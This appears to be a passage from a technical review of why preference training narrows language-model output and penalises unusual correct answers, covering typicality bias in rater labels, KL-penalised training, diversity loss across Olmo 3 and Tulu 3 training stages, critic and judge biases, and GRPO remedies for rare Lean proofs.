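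Neither method has been used to correct inherited values, which would be harder to correct than length bias. For a mathematics problem, we know that a long correct solution should score higher than a short wrong one. There is no such standard for how a reward model should weigh freedom against love, so a developer would have to choose one.

Removing one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, penalised length during policy training and got shorter answers, but the policy also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Lamparth proves that a successful correction, an excessive correction and one that only shifts the pressure to another bias can look identical on a fixed set of test answers, even to someone who knows the true reward. The difference appears only in the answers that the policy writes after training, so a correction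 for inherited tastes would have to be tested on those answers.

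## Raters' preference for typical text and how training amplifies it

Preference labels can make a reward model favor typical text, whichever base model it starts from. If raters prefer familiar wording, more labels from them will only make the reward model match that preference more closely.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters do have such a typicality bias and that it is a major cause of mode collapse. They repeat the claim in the paper's ICML 2026 abstract, calling the bias "fundamental" and "pervasive". Other researchers blame the training objective, or the example answers a model learns from before preference training. The disagreement matters because better labels will not help much if the training algorithm is the cause, whereas a better algorithm will reproduce the bias more faithfully if the cause is biased labels.

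### Why raters might favour familiar text

Zhang and colleagues base their hypothesis on findings from psychology. Besides the mere-exposure effect, they cite the availability heuristic (things that come to mind easily seem more likely), processing fluency (text that is easy to process seems truer and better), and schema congruity (people accept information less critically when it fits their expectations). A rater choosing between two good jokes about coffee would therefore lean towards the one that sounds more like other jokes.

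These findings predict the direction of the bias but not its size. Some of the apparent bias may also be a fair judgement of clarity, since readers benefit from text that is easy to process.

To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues split the reward into parts:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α·log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x).

Here r_true is the answer's real quality, the typicality weight α is the strength of the bias, and ε is noise. If α is positive, the more typical of two equally good answers gets the higher reward. The noise depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in any comparison of two answers to the same prompt. Every other trait that raters like, such as length or a friendly tone, therefore has to count as true quality or get mixed up with typicality.

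### The HelpSteer estimate

HelpSteer is a public dataset in which people rated individual answers on several qualities, including correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They computed each answer's log-likelihood per token under a large base model, then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to predict which answer was rated more helpful from the difference in log-likelihood. The coefficient on that difference is the estimate of α. They then refitted the model on all 28,283 pairs, adding the difference in correctness as a second predictor.

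| Base model | Pairs | α | Change in odds per standard deviation of typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6,874, equally correct | 0.57 | × 1.42 |
| GLM 4.5 | 6,874, equally correct | 0.65 | × 1.47 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28,283, adjusted for correctness | 0.46 | × 1.80 |
| GLM 4.5 | 28,283, adjusted for correctness | 0.49 | × 1.83 |

The standard errors are between 0.05 and 0.07, so none of these estimates is plausibly due to chance. An answer one standard deviation more typical than an equally correct one should get the higher helpfulness rating about 59% of the time.

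The full set of pairs gives a lower α but larger changes in odds because the change in odds also depends on how much the pairs vary in typicality. The Llama figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.62 among the equally correct pairs and about 1.29 in the full set. Pairs that differ in correctness therefore tend to differ more in typicality too. The equally correct pairs are the cleaner test because the regression doesn't have to separate the influence of typicality from that of correctness.

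### Four more datasets

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the bias in four other preference datasets. People compared summaries for OpenAI's TL;DR and rated answers for HelpSteer2, GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, and Skywork mixes several kinds of label. The team sampled 2,500 pairs from each dataset and counted how often the preferred answer was also the more probable one under each of five base models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The rate was consistently between 54% and 62%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

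This shows that preferred text tends to be typical, which is a weaker finding than a typicality bias. Most of these datasets have no separate correctness ratings, so the test could not hold quality fixed. The rates were generally higher with larger base models, but that doesn't help identify the cause. Larger models store more facts, so their probabilities probably track correctness more closely, which would raise the rate even if raters cared only about quality.

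The UltraFeedback result also isn't direct evidence about human psychology, because GPT-4 did the judging. It still matters for reward models that learn from such labels.

### From a slight bias to a narrow policy

KL-penalised training can turn a slight bias into a large loss of variety. The best policy multiplies the prior by exp(r/β). If r contains α·log π_ref, this factor contains π_ref raised to the power α/β. Combining that with the prior already in the formula gives

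π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Raters introduce, without anyone intending it, the same exponent that a developer knowingly chooses by using the endogenous reward. Any exponent above 1 shifts probability from less probable answers to more probable ones. Zhang and colleagues compare typicality to a tiebreaker, because when many answers are equally good, r_true is the same for all of them and only the sharpened prior determines which are more likely.

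Suppose a base model knows three equally good jokes about coffee and tells them with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If we assume α = 0.5, the best policy tells them this often:

| | First joke | Second joke | Third joke | Two requests get the same joke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias, any β | 60% | 30% | 10% | 46% |
| β = 0.5 (γ = 2) | 78% | 20% | 2% | 65% |
| β = 0.1 (γ = 6) | 98.5% | 1.5% | 0.002% | 97% |

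Lowering β to let the policy follow the reward more closely makes the collapse worse. If the raters were unbiased, lowering β would leave the three jokes in their original proportions.

A rarer answer can still win if it is good enough. Setting the probabilities of two answers equal under π* and solving for the difference in true reward gives the lead that the rarer one needs to draw level:

r_true(rare) − r_true(typical) = (α + β)·ln(p_typical/p_rare).

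For the first and third jokes, the logarithm is 1.79. At β = 0.1, the third joke needs a lead of 0.18 if raters are unbiased and 1.08 if α is 0.5. Suppose the third joke is better by 1.0. Unbiased raters would choose it over the first joke 73% of the time, and the best policy would produce it thousands of times as often as the first. Biased raters would choose it only 53% of the time, and the best policy would produce it about half as often as the first. Lowering β can remove the part of the required lead that comes from the penalty, but not the part that comes from α.

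If collapse were only sharpening, users could reverse it by raising the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are. Sampling at temperature γ would exactly undo the exponent for one-token answers, but only imperfectly for longer ones, because software applies the temperature to one token at a time. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) cites earlier work in which temperature could not recover the diversity lost in training. This is weak evidence that training does more than sharpen the prior uniformly.

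### Per-token estimates and whole answers

It would be a mistake to put the HelpSteer estimate of 0.57 straight into the formula for γ. Zhang and colleagues estimated it from log-likelihood per token, while the formula uses the log-likelihood of the whole answer. For answers of T tokens, the exponent therefore becomes

1 + α/(βT).

With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7 for a one-token answer, 1.11 for 50 tokens and 1.01 for 500. If the answers have different lengths, no single exponent describes the best policy.

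The bias still matters for long text, because collapse there usually means the same kind of answer rather than the same string of words. Suppose half of a base model's poems rhyme, and the rhyming poems have a log-likelihood per token 0.62 higher than the others, which is one standard deviation among the equally correct HelpSteer pairs. (The two kinds can still be equally common if there are many more possible poems without rhyme.) Each rhyming poem then gets about 0.35 of extra reward, whatever its length. At β = 1, this raises the share of rhyming poems from 50% to 59%. At β = 0.1, it multiplies their odds by 33, and 97% of the policy's poems rhyme.

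So the measured bias is large enough to cause serious collapse if the reward model learns all of it and the policy reaches the optimum, but neither is certain. The formula also assumes that raters favour text typical of the KL penalty's reference model. Zhang and colleagues measured typicality with base models, whereas the reference is usually an instruction-tuned model. The best policy would then combine the two models' distributions, and it would resemble a sharpened prior only as far as they agree.

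### What else the estimate may include

One of two answers with the same correctness rating may still be clearer, better organised or closer to what the user asked for, and a base model will often assign that answer a higher probability too. The regression counts all these differences in quality as typicality bias. HelpSteer also has ratings for coherence, complexity and verbosity, so a stricter analysis could hold those fixed as well.

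Length is another possible confounder. Tokens late in an answer have more context and are usually easier to predict, so long answers tend to have a higher log-likelihood per token. If raters also like long answers, the estimate of α will be too high. Correctness ratings are also coarse, so two answers with the same rating may not be equally correct.

A better experiment would show raters two wordings of the same content, one more predictable than the other. To test whether the bias contributes to collapse, researchers could also balance a preference dataset so that the preferred answer is the more typical one exactly half the time. They could then train one policy on the balanced data and another on an unbalanced sample of the same size, and compare how varied their answers are.

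Zhang and colleagues did neither, so their causal claim rests on the regression and the formula. Their remedy, a prompt that asks for several answers with their probabilities, increases variety. But it might do so whatever caused the collapse, so its success is little evidence for the hypothesis.

### Collapse with an unbiased reward

A policy can collapse even if its raters don't prefer typical text. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) works out what the closed-form solution implies for variety. Equally rewarded answers keep their original odds, so a correct answer that starts out rare stays rare. A small β also magnifies slight differences in reward. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 between two equally typical answers makes the higher-reward answer about 10⁴³ times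 more probable than the other.

A learned reward model rarely gives equally good answers identical scores, so accidental scoring errors alone can cause collapse. These errors would favour arbitrary answers, while typicality bias always favours typical ones, so comparing the answers a collapsed policy gives most often with those its base model gives most often would help distinguish the two causes.

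*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (ICLR 2026) has a title that is stronger than its result. The abstract claims only that common settings "tend to" concentrate the policy on one region of high reward, and in the paper's simulations, some values of β preserved more than one good answer.

Their remedy is close to a mirror image of typicality bias. They pick a probable answer z from among the good ones and give every answer y above a quality threshold the reward

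R(z) + β·(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)).

This amounts to a typicality weight of −β, so the exponent 1 + α/β is zero and all answers above the threshold are equally probable. Biased raters could still keep good but unusual answers below the threshold.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, instead judge a policy by whether it matches the split in raters' preferences. If 70% of raters prefer apples to oranges, the policy should choose apples 70% of the time. KL-penalised training misses this target even with a perfect reward model, because the resulting policy also depends on the reference model's preference. At β = 1, the policy's odds of choosing apples are the raters' odds times the reference model's odds. A reference model that chooses apples 90% of the time therefore produces a policy that chooses them 95% of the time.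 If the reference model chooses apples only 10% of the time, the policy chooses them 21% of the time, even though most raters prefer apples.

When the reference model is almost certain of one answer, the raters' preferences have little effect. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse. To see how often it might occur, they used Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B to sample two answers to each of many prompts. The reference models usually gave one answer a vastly higher probability than the other, while the reward models' preferences were more even.

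Xiao and colleagues suspect that differences in length may cause this imbalance. The reference model could give equally unequal probabilities to a short and a long answer that both recommend apples. The measurement shows that the reference model strongly favours particular strings of words, which is different from dropping a minority opinion.

Xiao and colleagues replaced the KL penalty, which distorts the raters' proportions by pulling the policy toward the reference model, with a term that rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many answers. In theory, this makes the policy match the raters' proportions, but without the penalty to keep its text readable, the policy drifted into meaningless text. OPT-1.3B's perplexity rose above 2,300, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. They then limited the new term to answers that are reasonably probable under the reference model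 and kept a KL penalty on the rest. This version reduced the mismatch between the policy and the reward model's preferences by 29% on Llama and 41% on OPT.

Training can make a model less varied than its base model only if responses differ in reward. Equal rewards would leave the prior unchanged, so neither the KL penalty nor an unequal prior can explain the loss of variety by itself. Typicality bias is only one source of differences in reward.

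*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that RLHF also heavily over-represents the majority when raters disagree. With the 70–30 split in favour of apples, a reference model that favours neither fruit and β = 0.1, the optimal policy favours apples by about 4,800 to 1. This can happen even if no rater cares about typicality, because most of them prefer apples.

### When common answers get larger updates

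Collapse can also come from the way a policy learns. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study training that simply maximises the average reward. In a simplified model where every answer i has its own adjustable score and probability pᵢ, they prove that

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢ·aᵢ − pⱼ·aⱼ,

where a is an answer's advantage over the policy's current average reward. Each answer's update is its advantage times its own probability. If two answers are equally good, the more common one gets the larger update, which makes it more common still.

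For example, suppose a policy gives two correct answers with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3 and a wrong answer with probability 0.2. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2. Their updates are probability times advantage, or 0.10 and 0.06, so the likelier answer gains more. By the time the wrong answer has fallen to 1%, the likelier answer's share of the correct responses has risen from 62.5% to about 79%.

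The complete collapse that Sinha and colleagues call inevitable happens in this example only in the very long run, because the advantage of the correct answers shrinks towards zero as the wrong one disappears. They also present the equation as independent of any KL penalty, provided that the objective is still expected return. But a KL penalty changes the objective, and the best policy under the new objective keeps equally rewarded answers in their original proportions.

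Their experiments still provide good evidence that collapse doesn't require raters. They used HypoSpace, a set of reasoning problems with many valid answers that a program can check, so no one's taste in text affected the rewards. The policy still collapsed when trained with GRPO, a standard algorithm. It found 16% of the valid answers on causal problems, 32% on three-dimensional reconstruction and 10% on Boolean problems. Dividing each reward by how often its answer appeared among the sampled ones raised these figures to 44%, 90% and 61%.

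### Diversity lost before preference training

Karouzos and colleagues studied where the loss of diversity occurs in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers release the data and the model from each stage of training. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt from a 7-billion-parameter model, across 15 tasks ranging from school mathematics to story writing, and used numerical representations of sentences to measure how much the answers differed in meaning.

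Two versions, Think and Instruct, go through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then preference training with DPO, then reinforcement learning. By the end, Think keeps 38% of the base model's diversity and Instruct keeps 34%. Nearly all of Think's loss happens during supervised fine-tuning, which uses no preference labels.

Narrow training data seems to be the main reason. Think learned from about 2.3 million examples from just two other models. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model, continued on examples from a wider range of sources, and regained a median of 40% of the lost diversity.

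Supervised fine-tuning does not have to reduce the variety of a model's output. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, prove that it can leave a model either less or more varied than its training data, and that the gap closes as the model learns the data better. They tested this by fine-tuning four small instruction-tuned models on people's answers to three large surveys. Before fine-tuning, in three of the four models, two answers from the same model typically matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people's answers. Afterwards, all four were close to the human level. If a fine-tuned model lacks variety, its training examples may have lacked it too.

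A third group of Olmo models, RL-Zero, was trained without supervised fine-tuning or preference training. These models kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, even though they were trained for reward with no KL penalty. The feedback loop that Sinha and colleagues describe did little damage here. But RL-Zero models also learned less, solving 50–61% of school mathematics problems compared with 93% for Think, and further training might have reduced their diversity further.

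Some of the drop in diversity is harmless, because a model that stops making mistakes no longer produces a variety of wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues separated this part from the rest by comparing only correct answers. The share of the drop that remained was 83% on a test of following precise instructions, 57–64% on mathematics, and 38% and less than 10% on two programming tests.

On most tasks, Olmo's range of words and phrases stayed stable or grew during training, while its range of meanings shrank. If raters or judges simply preferred predictable wording, both ranges should have narrowed. In such models, they may be rewarding conventional content more than conventional phrasing.

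### How much typicality bias can explain

Measurements of diversity after each training stage put a rough limit on how much of the collapse comes directly from preference labels. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems from Tulu 3, which is built on Llama 3.1 70B. It fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. The table compares these results with those for Olmo 3 and gives each change as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

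| Model and tasks | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Preference training's share of the losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think, 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 6% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 15 tasks | −38 | −23 | −5 | 35% |
| Tulu 3 70B, poems | −54 | −22 | – | 29% |

On these figures, typicality bias in the preference labels can directly explain at most about a third of the collapse, and almost none of it in Olmo 3 Think. Its real share is probably smaller, because preference training also removes bad answers and amplifies small differences in quality. The bias could still matter for poems, where DPO cut the variety left in Tulu 3 after fine-tuning by almost half.

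Human raters probably had little direct influence on Olmo 3. Its preference pairs come largely from Delta Learning, a method that treats the answer from the stronger of two models as the preferred one. Olmo 3 Instruct adds pairs that GPT models judged. A preference for typical text could still enter through these judges, or through Delta Learning if stronger models write more typical text.

Some of the effect listed in the table under supervised fine-tuning may come indirectly from raters' tastes. Some of Instruct's example answers came from GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences. If OpenAI's raters favoured typical text, Olmo could have learned to write it from GPT-4's answers, without any preference labels.

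## Correct answers that the model finds unlikely

A preference for familiar text makes jokes less varied. It can also reduce accuracy on questions that have a right answer, because that answer is sometimes one people rarely write.

### Likely text and common misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests such cases with 817 questions on 38 subjects, including health, law and finance. Each question invites a false answer that some people believe. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. The smallest answered "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative.

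The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models usually did worse than smaller ones from the same family. Lin and colleagues suggest that a larger model learns its training text more closely, including the mistakes that people often repeat. Larger models did better on trivia questions that had the same form but involved no common misconception, which supports this explanation.

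In one version of the test, Lin and colleagues measured the likelihood each model assigned to several true and false reference answers, instead of having it write its own. A model's score was the share of that likelihood on the true answers. Most models scored below chance, and again the larger ones did worse. The endogenous reward ranks answers in nearly the same way, so on these questions it would have rewarded those models for repeating misconceptions.

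This doesn't mean that likely text is usually false. Lin and colleagues wrote the questions to get wrong answers from the largest GPT-3 model, and while writing the first 437, they dropped any that it consistently answered correctly.

TruthfulQA is now mainly of historical interest. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a few simple rules could in theory score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version with the question hidden. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) responded in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* with a version that gives a model one true and one false answer, as similar in length and format as possible. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, probably came close to human performance on this version. Some shortcuts remain. *Judging by the cover* describes a classifier that tells true answers from false ones in the new version using six surface cues, such as negations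 and hedging.

The new version also has the model choose an answer instead of scoring the likelihood it assigns to each one, so a model could assign the misconception a higher likelihood and still choose correctly.

### How critics treat unfamiliar solutions

A critic is a model judge that checks a solution step by step and must decide whether it is correct, but its decision may still depend on how familiar the solution looks. Tian, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this on mathematics in *Rectify Evaluation Preference*. They had three instruction-tuned models, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, solve competition problems. They collected 630 sets of three solutions, one from each model, in which all three reached the same final answer. That answer was correct in half the sets and wrong in the other half. The same three models then served as critics.

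Tian and colleagues' measure, the balance indicator, is the share of wrong solutions that a critic accepts minus the share of correct solutions that it rejects. A critic that accepts 30% of wrong solutions and rejects 10% of correct ones has a balance of 0.2. They sorted the solutions into ten groups by their perplexity under the critic. For all three critics, the balance fell as perplexity rose, and the trend was statistically significant.

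The balance can fall because the critic rejects more correct solutions or because it catches more wrong ones, and the perplexity analysis doesn't separate the two. The results broken down by each solution's author come closer to separating them. This table gives the percentage of correct solutions that each critic rejected.

| Critic | Llama's solutions | Mistral's solutions | Qwen's solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
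| Qwen2 7B | 17.1 | 30.8 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.0 | 52.4 | 26.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.7 | 5.1 | 4.1 |

The Qwen critic's results fit the hypothesis best. It rejected correct solutions by Mistral about five times as often as correct solutions by Qwen, although the problems and final answers were the same. The Llama critic rejected Qwen's correct solutions about as often as its own, and Mistral's about twice as often. Since critics from two families rejected Mistral's correct solutions more often, those solutions may really be harder to follow. The Mistral critic's results are not very informative, because it accepted almost everything, including about 90% of the wrong solutions.

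Problem difficulty could also explain the perplexity trend. The ten groups pool solutions to different problems, and harder problems may lead to solutions that are both less predictable and harder to check. Comparing perplexities within each set of three would have controlled for difficulty.

The way Tian and colleagues selected solutions could also hide part of the effect. They discarded any solution for which the verdict of a second model, trained to check reasoning steps, differed from the answer key. If that model also tends to mark unusual reasoning as wrong, this step will have removed some of the correct but unusual solutions that matter most here.

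### Training critics to accept unusual solutions

Tian and colleagues then trained the critics with GRPO, rewarding right verdicts and, for wrong solutions, finding the first mistake. GRPO has the critic write several critiques of the same solution and makes the ones that earn more than average more probable. The perplexity-aware version multiplies each critique's advantage by a weight. For a verdict of "correct", the weight is

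(perplexity of the solution) / (average perplexity of solutions with the same true label and the same verdict).

When a correct solution is accepted, its weight is its perplexity divided by the average perplexity of accepted correct solutions. If that average is 2, accepting a correct solution with a perplexity of 3 counts 1.5 times as much as usual. For a verdict of "wrong", the method inverts the fraction, so rejecting a wrong solution counts for more when the solution is predictable. The method also averages the loss separately over correct and wrong solutions before combining the two.

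The table averages the results over the three authors' solutions. All figures are percentages.

| Critic | Training | Accuracy | Correct solutions rejected | Wrong solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | None | 64.7 | 18.1 | 52.5 |
| | GRPO | 74.8 | 42.9 | 7.6 |
| | Perplexity-aware | 79.8 | 28.8 | 11.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 64.1 | 35.2 | 36.6 |
| | GRPO | 75.6 | 42.8 | 6.1 |
| | Perplexity-aware | 77.9 | 30.5 | 13.7 |
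| Mistral 7B | None | 52.4 | 5.3 | 89.9 |
| | GRPO | 68.4 | 47.9 | 15.2 |
| | Perplexity-aware | 68.8 | 43.5 | 18.8 |

Ordinary GRPO made the critics more accurate overall but also much more likely to reject solutions, including correct ones. The Qwen critic went from rejecting 18% of correct solutions to rejecting 43%. Perplexity-aware training reversed more than half of that increase, though the critic accepted slightly more wrong solutions. Before training, the Qwen critic's rejection rate was 24 percentage points higher for Mistral's correct solutions than for Qwen's own. That gap fell to 20 points after GRPO and to 9 points after perplexity-aware training.

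The perplexity weights account for most, but not all, of the Qwen critic's improvement over ordinary GRPO. Its accuracy was 78.5% with the weights but without the separate averaging. With only the averaging, its two kinds of error were better balanced, but its accuracy was clearly lower. The Mistral critic's gain is small enough to be chance.

### Judges that favour their own answers

Critics may mark down other models' solutions because the text is unfamiliar or because something else about it shows that it isn't their own. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri argue in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025, first released in 2024) that unfamiliarity is the reason. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two chatbots. As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer and 42.5% of the time when they preferred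 the other chatbot's.

Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so they tested the explanation on six older open models. For four of these, verdicts depended on perplexity more strongly than human votes did. In most of the models, the pattern was about the same whether or not the judge had written one of the two answers. They conclude that judges prefer their own text because it has low perplexity. In later tests, the verdicts of Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also depended on perplexity more strongly than human votes did.

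One of the six models, an OpenAssistant model built on Pythia, doesn't fit this account. It favoured low-perplexity answers more than people did, yet it slightly undervalued its own answers. Something besides perplexity must have made it undervalue them. Because the comparison uses human votes as the standard, it also would not detect any typicality bias that people and judges share.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two explanations by giving judges a list of yes-or-no criteria for each answer. A program can check some of these criteria, such as whether a text contains commas or whether code passes a test. They measured how often each judge wrongly passed criteria that an answer had failed. They then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for unrelated models' answers, so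 a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of its own failures and 2% of other models' failures, a ratio of about 20.

For nine open-weight judges, Pombal and colleagues sorted all the answers by perplexity and compared own and other answers within the same quarter. If low perplexity fully explained self-preference, the ratio should fall to about 1. These are the ratios in the quarter with the lowest perplexity:

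| Test | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1.48 | 1.10–2.61 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 1.03 | 1.01–1.06 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.94 | 0.89–1.03 |

Self-preference remains clear on programming, is barely present on medical advice and disappears on following instructions. The perplexity control is also coarse, because a judge's own answers rarely fell outside the lowest quarter and may well have had lower perplexity than the other answers within it. On LiveCodeBench, whether the judge recognised its own work separated the cases better. The ratio was 1.88 for answers the judge identified as its own and 0.72 for those it did not.

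Perplexity therefore probably doesn't fully explain self-preference, at least for code. But judges could still favour predictable text whoever wrote it, and Pombal and colleagues' comparison doesn't rule that out. Their ratio also counts wrong work that a judge passes, not correct work that it fails. In a ranking, though, the two errors can do similar harm, because a judge that passes a familiar wrong answer can place it level with an unfamiliar right one.

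### Style errors and typicality errors

Trained reward models also make errors that look like a bias toward typical text. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features of chatbot writing: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite answers to add one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Four reward models, three language models acting as judges, and people then compared the two versions.

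The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs on average. They disagreed most about vague answers and jargon (more than half of the pairs) and least about lists. The judges picked the flattering version 75–85% of the time, while people were evenly split.

Some of the errors come from the training labels. When only one answer in a training pair used a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the five features correlated on average at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which an answer with the unwanted feature loses. Disagreement with people fell to 32.5% overall, although it rose slightly for lists and flattery.

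These are errors of style, and we shouldn't count them as typicality bias without measuring how predictable each version is. A vague answer is probably more predictable than a specific one, but jargon may be less predictable than plain words. One example replaces "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure" with a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis". A reward model that prefers the second sentence could be favouring the less typical text. Computing the log-likelihood per token of both versions under a few base models would show whether each feature makes text more or less predictable. The queries were all in English, so the results don't measure judges' biases between languages.

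### From judges to reward models

Most of the evidence that scorers give lower scores to unusual correct answers comes from judges, including the critics, rather than trained reward models. A reward model has a separate scoring head, which could learn from preference training to ignore how predictable an answer is.

The findings matter most for a reward model that learns from a judge's labels. If the untrained Qwen critic labelled the training data, it would mark Mistral's correct solutions as wrong about five times as often as Qwen's.

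The case is weaker for reward models trained on human labels or answer keys. Fein and colleagues found that familiarity with one language model's style accounts for about 1% of the variation in rewards, but they had subtracted the familiarity that language models share. Tian and colleagues' benchmark would allow a better test because it has 315 sets of three correct solutions to the same problem. A researcher could score the solutions with a reward model and check whether those with higher perplexity tend to score lower within each set. This would hold correctness and difficulty fixed, though the researcher would still need to account for differences in clarity.

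### What a perfect checker leaves unsolved

When a program checks the answers, the typicality weight in the reward is zero. For example, Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can verify, accepts any valid proof, however strange it looks. But a policy learns only from the proofs it writes. If a valid proof has a probability of one in a thousand, a group of 32 attempts will include it about 3% of the time, and the checker cannot reward it in the other groups.

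In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) found that training can do little to reinforce rare proofs even when the policy writes them. They trained a theorem-proving model with GRPO on about 9,600 theorems, using Lean to check the proofs. Training made the model much more likely to prove a theorem within 1 or 16 attempts, but with up to 512 attempts it did worse than it had before GRPO.

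The number of attempts matters because of how rare successes add up. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose training raises p, the chance that one attempt proves a theorem, by a fifth. For an easy theorem with p = 1/2, 512 attempts were already almost certain to include a proof. For a hard theorem with p = 1/512, the chance of finding a proof in 512 attempts rises from 63% to 70%. So a model that gets many attempts gains mainly from making its rare proofs more common.

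He and colleagues checked whether GRPO did this. For each theorem, they ranked the correct proofs by their probability before GRPO training and recorded which ones became more probable afterward. Training usually raised the probability of the most probable proofs and almost never raised that of the least probable, a pattern they call rank bias. They saw it again in a toy problem with 128 possible actions and a small network, so it doesn't depend on language or pretraining.

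GRPO's objective counts a 20% increase in probability equally for rare and common proofs. He et al. therefore suspect that the bias towards common proofs comes from the optimiser, which turns the objective into changes in the weights. Sinha et al.'s equation suggests another reason, because it gives the more common of two equally good answers the larger update, though they derived it for a simpler kind of training.

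### Paying more for rare proofs

The first remedy from He and colleagues is to change the reward. A correct proof earns from about 0.75, if it is the most probable of 32 attempts, to about 1, if it is the least probable. Incorrect proofs still earn 0. The method ignores groups whose attempts all succeeded or all failed, so the checker's verdict remains the main signal.

Training can make a correct proof less probable, although He and colleagues state that the verdict still decides whether each proof becomes more or less probable. If 31 of the 32 proofs are correct, the group's average reward is about 0.84. The most probable proof, though correct, earns less than that, so its probability falls. This may be harmless, or even useful, on theorems that the model has already mastered.

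The second remedy is to take several training steps on each batch of proofs. GRPO stops rewarding a proof once its probability has risen by a set fraction. Common proofs reach this limit first, so the later steps reinforce the rare ones.

He and colleagues counted how many of the 9,600 training theorems each version solved, with 32 attempts at each theorem.

| Training | Theorems solved |
|---|---|
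| None | 7,707 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 7,860 |
| Two steps per batch | 8,008 |
| Higher reward for rare proofs | 8,023 |
| Both | 8,065 |

The combined method improved on the untrained model by more than twice as much as ordinary GRPO did. On held-out theorems, both remedies raised the success rate when the model was allowed many attempts, but the higher reward for rare proofs slightly lowered it when the model was allowed only one or two.

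The last three versions in the table also used a stronger KL penalty, with β raised from 0.02 to 0.10. On its own, this penalty stopped the decline at large numbers of attempts but brought little improvement over the untrained model. The untrained model's proofs were more varied than the trained model's, so staying close to it helped preserve rare correct proofs here but did not make them more common.

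### A perplexity bonus

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE* (short for Curiosity-Driven Exploration), use perplexity directly. Their reward for an answer is

r + ω·min(|r|/κ, c·B),

where r is the checker's reward and B is minus the log-likelihood per token under the policy being trained. The constant c sets the scale of the bonus, κ caps it at a fraction of the checker's reward, and the weight ω shrinks during training. Below the cap, this amounts to a negative typicality weight, the opposite of a reward for confidence.

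Suppose correct answers earn 1, wrong answers earn −1, ω is 1 and κ is 2. A predictable answer gets a bonus of 0.1, and a very surprising one reaches the cap of 0.5.

| | Predictable | Surprising |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Wrong | −0.9 | −0.5 |

The reward is highest when the model gives a correct answer low probability, and the penalty is largest when it gives a wrong answer high probability. The cap ensures that no wrong answer can receive a higher reward than a correct one.

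Dai and colleagues trained one small pretrained model, Qwen3-4B-Base (4 billion parameters), on mathematics problems with known answers. The bonus produced modest gains. The model's average score on four tests rose from 48.2% with ordinary GRPO to 50.6% with the bonus. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult school competition, its chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts rose from 41.9% to 48.5%.

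The bonus raised the average only when it shrank during training. A bonus kept at full strength throughout left the average at 48.2%, the same as with no bonus. The best schedule kept the bonus strong early and then removed it abruptly. This makes sense, because a constant bonus keeps pushing the policy away from correct answers it has learned.

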